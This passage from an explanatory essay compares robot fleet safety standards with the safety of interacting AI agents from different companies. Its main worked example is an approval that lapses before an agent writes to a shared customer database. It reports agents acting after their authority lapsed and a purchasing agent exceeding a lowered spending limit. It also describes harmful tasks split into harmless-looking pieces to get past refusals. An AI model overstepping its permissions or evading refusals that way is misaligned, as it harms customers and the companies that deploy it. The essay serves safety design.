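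| Permissions should be limited, expire and have a defined result when contact is lost | Base, release zones, expiry times | A short permission for one exact change | Holds well for changes, poorly for information |
| Someone must assess the combined system, and again after each change | Integrator's risk assessment, management of change | Joint tests by the companies involved | Holds where the companies know one another |
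| Incident reports must record every party | Logs from every fleet nearby | Logs from every company whose agent took part | Holds, with a narrower meaning of "party" |

### A common message format

Two companies can agree on the fields in a message and still interpret them differently. Reid and colleagues give "deadline" and "authorised" as examples. Suppose a retailer's agent marks a customer's complaint as "closed", and a delivery firm's agent interprets this as a closed account and cancels the next delivery. Neither program reports an error.

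Agents have an advantage over robots here because they can ask questions in plain English. A delivery agent that is unsure what "closed" means can ask. Common definitions also help, and Reid and colleagues suggest writing them into the companies' agreement. Together, these measures should prevent many misunderstandings, provided the agent notices that it may have misunderstood. They won't resolve competition for scarce parts, such as who gets the last 40 drive wheels.

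### A safeguard that works without the coordinator

A robot's scanner and brakes work without the network. An agent's nearest equivalent is to quit a task on its own. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) found that adding an instruction to quit in risky or unclear situations made agents substantially safer, with little loss in completed tasks. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) describes safe behaviour after an explicit stop: the agent makes no further changes, keeps a record of where it was, and waits for explicit permission to resume. Requiring this permission is much like requiring a manual reset after a robot's emergency stop.

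But both depend on the language model to comply, whereas a robot has a separate safety controller that overrides its navigation software. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gave five language models tasks with instructions that stated when they were allowed to act. In some tasks, their authority lapsed partway through. When told in time that it had lapsed, three models almost always held back, and the other two did so less often. Without a notice, all five mostly went ahead, even when they could have looked up the change.

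A limit in the service that carries out the action is therefore a closer counterpart to the scanner. For example, a payment service could refuse any transfer above €5,000, whatever the agent sends.

A scanner only has to measure the distance to an object, but no similarly simple measurement reveals harm from an agent. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no algorithm can always predict whether an agent will run a program that does the same as a known dangerous one. They construct an agent that first runs some harmless program and starts the dangerous one only if the first program finishes. Predicting what this agent will do therefore requires predicting whether an arbitrary program ever finishes, which no algorithm can do for all programs. If memory and running time are limited, an answer exists in principle, but finding it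 is still intractable.

This proof rules out a perfect filter, but narrow limits are still useful. The payment service can refuse a €6,000 payment without predicting the agent's behaviour, just as a scanner can detect a person in the aisle without determining why they are there. Companies can build such limits for payments, deletions and access to data, but not for every way an agent might mislead a customer.

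### Two companies' agents and one customer database

The most useful lessons from robot fleets for AI agents concern permissions. Reid and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent that checks its spending limit once, at the start of a negotiation lasting several days. Its company then lowers the limit from $20,000 to $10,000, but the agent still closes a deal above the new limit.

A shared database has the same problem. Suppose a retailer runs a customer database that its own agent and a delivery firm's agent both edit. The database numbers each version of a record so a program can show which version it has read.

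| Time | Event | Version of the record |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The delivery agent reads a customer's record and asks to replace the home address with a pickup point | 7 |
| 10:01 | The retailer approves this change until 10:06, and the agent then loses its connection | 7 |
| 10:03 | The customer calls to keep home delivery, and the retailer withdraws its approval | 7 |
| 10:05 | The agent reconnects and sends the change | 7 |

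Since 1999, HTTP has supported version checks that can block edits based on an old copy, according to *S-Bus* (2026). Such a check doesn't help here because the record is still at version 7, so the database accepts a change that the retailer no longer allows. The expiry time doesn't help either, because the agent returns a minute before then.

Santos-Grueiro proposes checking the approval in the same operation that writes the change. If one company runs both the approval service and the database, the database can check whether the approval is still valid. If different companies run them, the approval service issues an expiring, single-use reservation for that exact change, and the database uses it up as part of the write. In the example, the service would not issue a reservation at 10:05, so the address would not change.

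The database also has to check that a single approval is both still valid and for the current version of the record. Suppose the retailer approves the change for version 7, someone edits the record to version 8, and the retailer approves the change again for version 8 but then withdraws this second approval. If the database checked the two conditions separately, it could let the change through, because the first approval is still valid and the second is for version 8. It should refuse the change because no valid approval covers version 8.

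In one respect this is easier than managing a corridor, because an agent that can't reach the database can't change anything in it, whereas a robot that has lost contact keeps driving to the end of its base. The database can also measure the expiry time by its own clock, so a slow clock at the delivery firm makes no difference. A withdrawal may still come too late if the approval service has already issued a reservation. In that case, the retailer should assume that the change may still happen until the database confirms that it won't or the reservation expires, much as fleet control treats a revoked zone permission as granted until the robot confirms the revocation.

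A permission that works only once also keeps an agent that never received a confirmation from paying the same refund twice.

Some evidence suggests that the method works. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, three models fixed software bugs and then tried to publish the result after their approval had lapsed. All twelve attempts succeeded with only a version check, but none did with the approval check. In eleven cases, the agent instead published to a test environment, for which it had separate permission. The check added less than a millisecond on average. The problem also occurs in real products. Santos-Grueiro found seventeen security advisories for three agent products. In twelve, the approval didn't cover what the agent did, and in five, the approval remained in effect after the facts behind it had changed.

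The retailer still has to decide what its own agent may do while the delivery agent is working on the record. It could lock the record until 10:06, but its agent might then wait for minutes because of someone else's lost connection. *CoAgent* (2026) proposes repairing conflicts instead of locking records or rejecting changes, because both waste an agent's long and intensive computation. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends locking data before an agent reads it if wasted computation would be a greater loss than missed cooperation. A short lock seems fine for one address. Repair is more attractive when an hour's work on a hundred records is at stake, though someone has to check that the repaired result makes sense.

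The approval check leaves several things open:

- It can't tell whether the retailer should have approved the change in the first place.
- It protects only changes that go through it. If the delivery firm keeps its own copy of the addresses, its drivers may use that.
- It can't make the delivery agent forget a phone number it has already read or passed on.
- If the approval service fails, nobody can change an address, which is safe for the data but not necessarily for a customer who is waiting for medicine.
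- It doesn't settle a conflict of aims. The delivery firm may prefer pickup points because they are cheaper, and the retailer may have promised home delivery.

Reversing the change afterwards does not always undo its effects. Restoring the old address takes a second, but the van may already have left. Chan and colleagues also warn that easy reversals could make developers and users less careful, because someone else would suffer the consequences of their mistakes.

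### Assessing the combined system

Two robots can each stop for a person and still hit each other, so someone has to assess them together. Franco and Gershenson show that AI agents that are provably safe alone can also be unsafe as a group. In one experiment they cite, a combination of models produced vulnerable code in 43% of trials, compared with 3% for the models alone. In another, models refused 88 to 96% of harmful tasks presented whole, but only about 6 to 17% of those split into harmless-looking pieces. These experiments involved deliberate misuse, so they provide little evidence of how often agents fail together by accident, but they do show that testing each model separately can miss a great deal.

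Safety engineering offers some methods for a joint assessment. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending the "operational design domain", a description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work, from automated driving to AI in general. It is much like the operating environments in R15.08. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) applies the idea to groups of agents and includes in the domain the messages, tasks and login details that pass between them. An agent outside its domain should halt, refuse or call for help.

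*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to advanced AI. STPA is a hazard analysis that models a system as layers of controllers, lists the commands that could be unsafe, and traces how each could come about. It would also suit the customer database, where "approval withdrawn too late" is the kind of unsafe command it is meant to identify.

It is much harder to say who would do this work. An integrator can walk through a warehouse and measure the aisles, but the retailer can't inspect the delivery firm's agent. Reid and colleagues suggest that companies test their agents together in a shared environment. A company that doesn't know which agents its own will deal with can build plausible substitutes to test against, though it will learn less that way. Updates are also a bigger problem than they are with robots. A robot maker's update affects its own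 fleets, while an update to a popular language model could change the behaviour of agents at thousands of companies on the same day. Few of those companies will repeat a joint test that quickly.

Certificates have a mixed record as a way around this. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. A retailer and its delivery firm can reasonably agree on joint tests and on notice before updates. But on the open internet nobody can assess the whole system, so a company should limit what its own agent can do there.

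### Recording every party

In the database example, as in the robot accident at the crossing, an investigator needs both companies' records. The delivery firm's log shows an approval at 10:01 and a change at 10:05, but only the retailer's log shows the withdrawal at 10:03.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on the views of 23 experts, finds that no standard exists for reporting security incidents with AI agents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and share them with investigators on request. Reid and colleagues add that each company should sign its own records in a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The signature keeps the company from changing its account later, though it doesn't prove that the record is true.

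Nearly everything AI agents do already passes through a computer, which should make them easier to investigate than robots, but companies hold the evidence. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that outside investigators often depend on an AI provider's voluntary cooperation. Logs can also contain customers' private data, and companies may fear that sharing them would harm their reputation. Aviation handles part of this problem through confidential reporting, which Chan and colleagues suggest for agents too.

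"Every party" also needs a limit. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes agents that pick up harmful strategies from thousands of others on a shared platform, so nobody can trace the harm to one person's choices. A report can't list all of those agents, but it could reasonably list every agent that read, changed or approved the affected data, and the company behind each one.

### Who answers for an agent?

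A robot can be traced through its serial number and the site where it works. For agents, Chan and colleagues propose "identity binding", which links an agent or its actions to a person or company. The link need not be public, as long as an authorised party can follow it after an incident. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) offers a way to trace agents without registering them all in advance. An authority plants distinctive text where the agent will read it, and the agent's vendor then searches its own systems for that text.

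Arbel and colleagues object that such schemes establish only which human is behind an agent, which they call "thin" identity. That human may be careful and still unable to foresee what the agent does. They argue that the law therefore also needs "thick" identity, which picks out the agents themselves as lasting units with coherent goals, so that penalties can influence them. They propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It would hold money and computing power and could lose them in court, which should give the agents in charge a reason to avoid harm and to keep out agents with other goals.

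The argument for A-corps depends on agents responding to penalties as a business would, and on badly run A-corps going bankrupt before they do much damage. A-corps also seem unnecessary for the customer database. Both companies are known and can be sued, so thin identity is enough. The argument is stronger for agents that work for months with little supervision.

Knowing who is behind an agent doesn't settle who is liable, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is unclear whether existing liability law is adequate, partly because responsibility is spread among model developers, application builders, deployers and users. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would decide cases by how the person and the agent worked together, with the log of their interaction as the main evidence. If the agent was only a tool, ordinary product law would apply.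 If they planned together, courts could borrow from the rules for contractors and professional advice. If the agent drifted from its task, Yao compares it to an employee who leaves their work for personal business, and also considers strict product liability. In the database example, the log might show whether the delivery firm told its agent to favour pickup points or the agent started doing so by itself.

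Robot standards divide duties among makers, integrators and users, but agents have no established integrator. The retailer's role is closest to that of a warehouse's user, because it runs the database and decides who gets access. It can make short-lived permissions, notice of updates and shared logs conditions of access, and shut out an agent whose company refuses.
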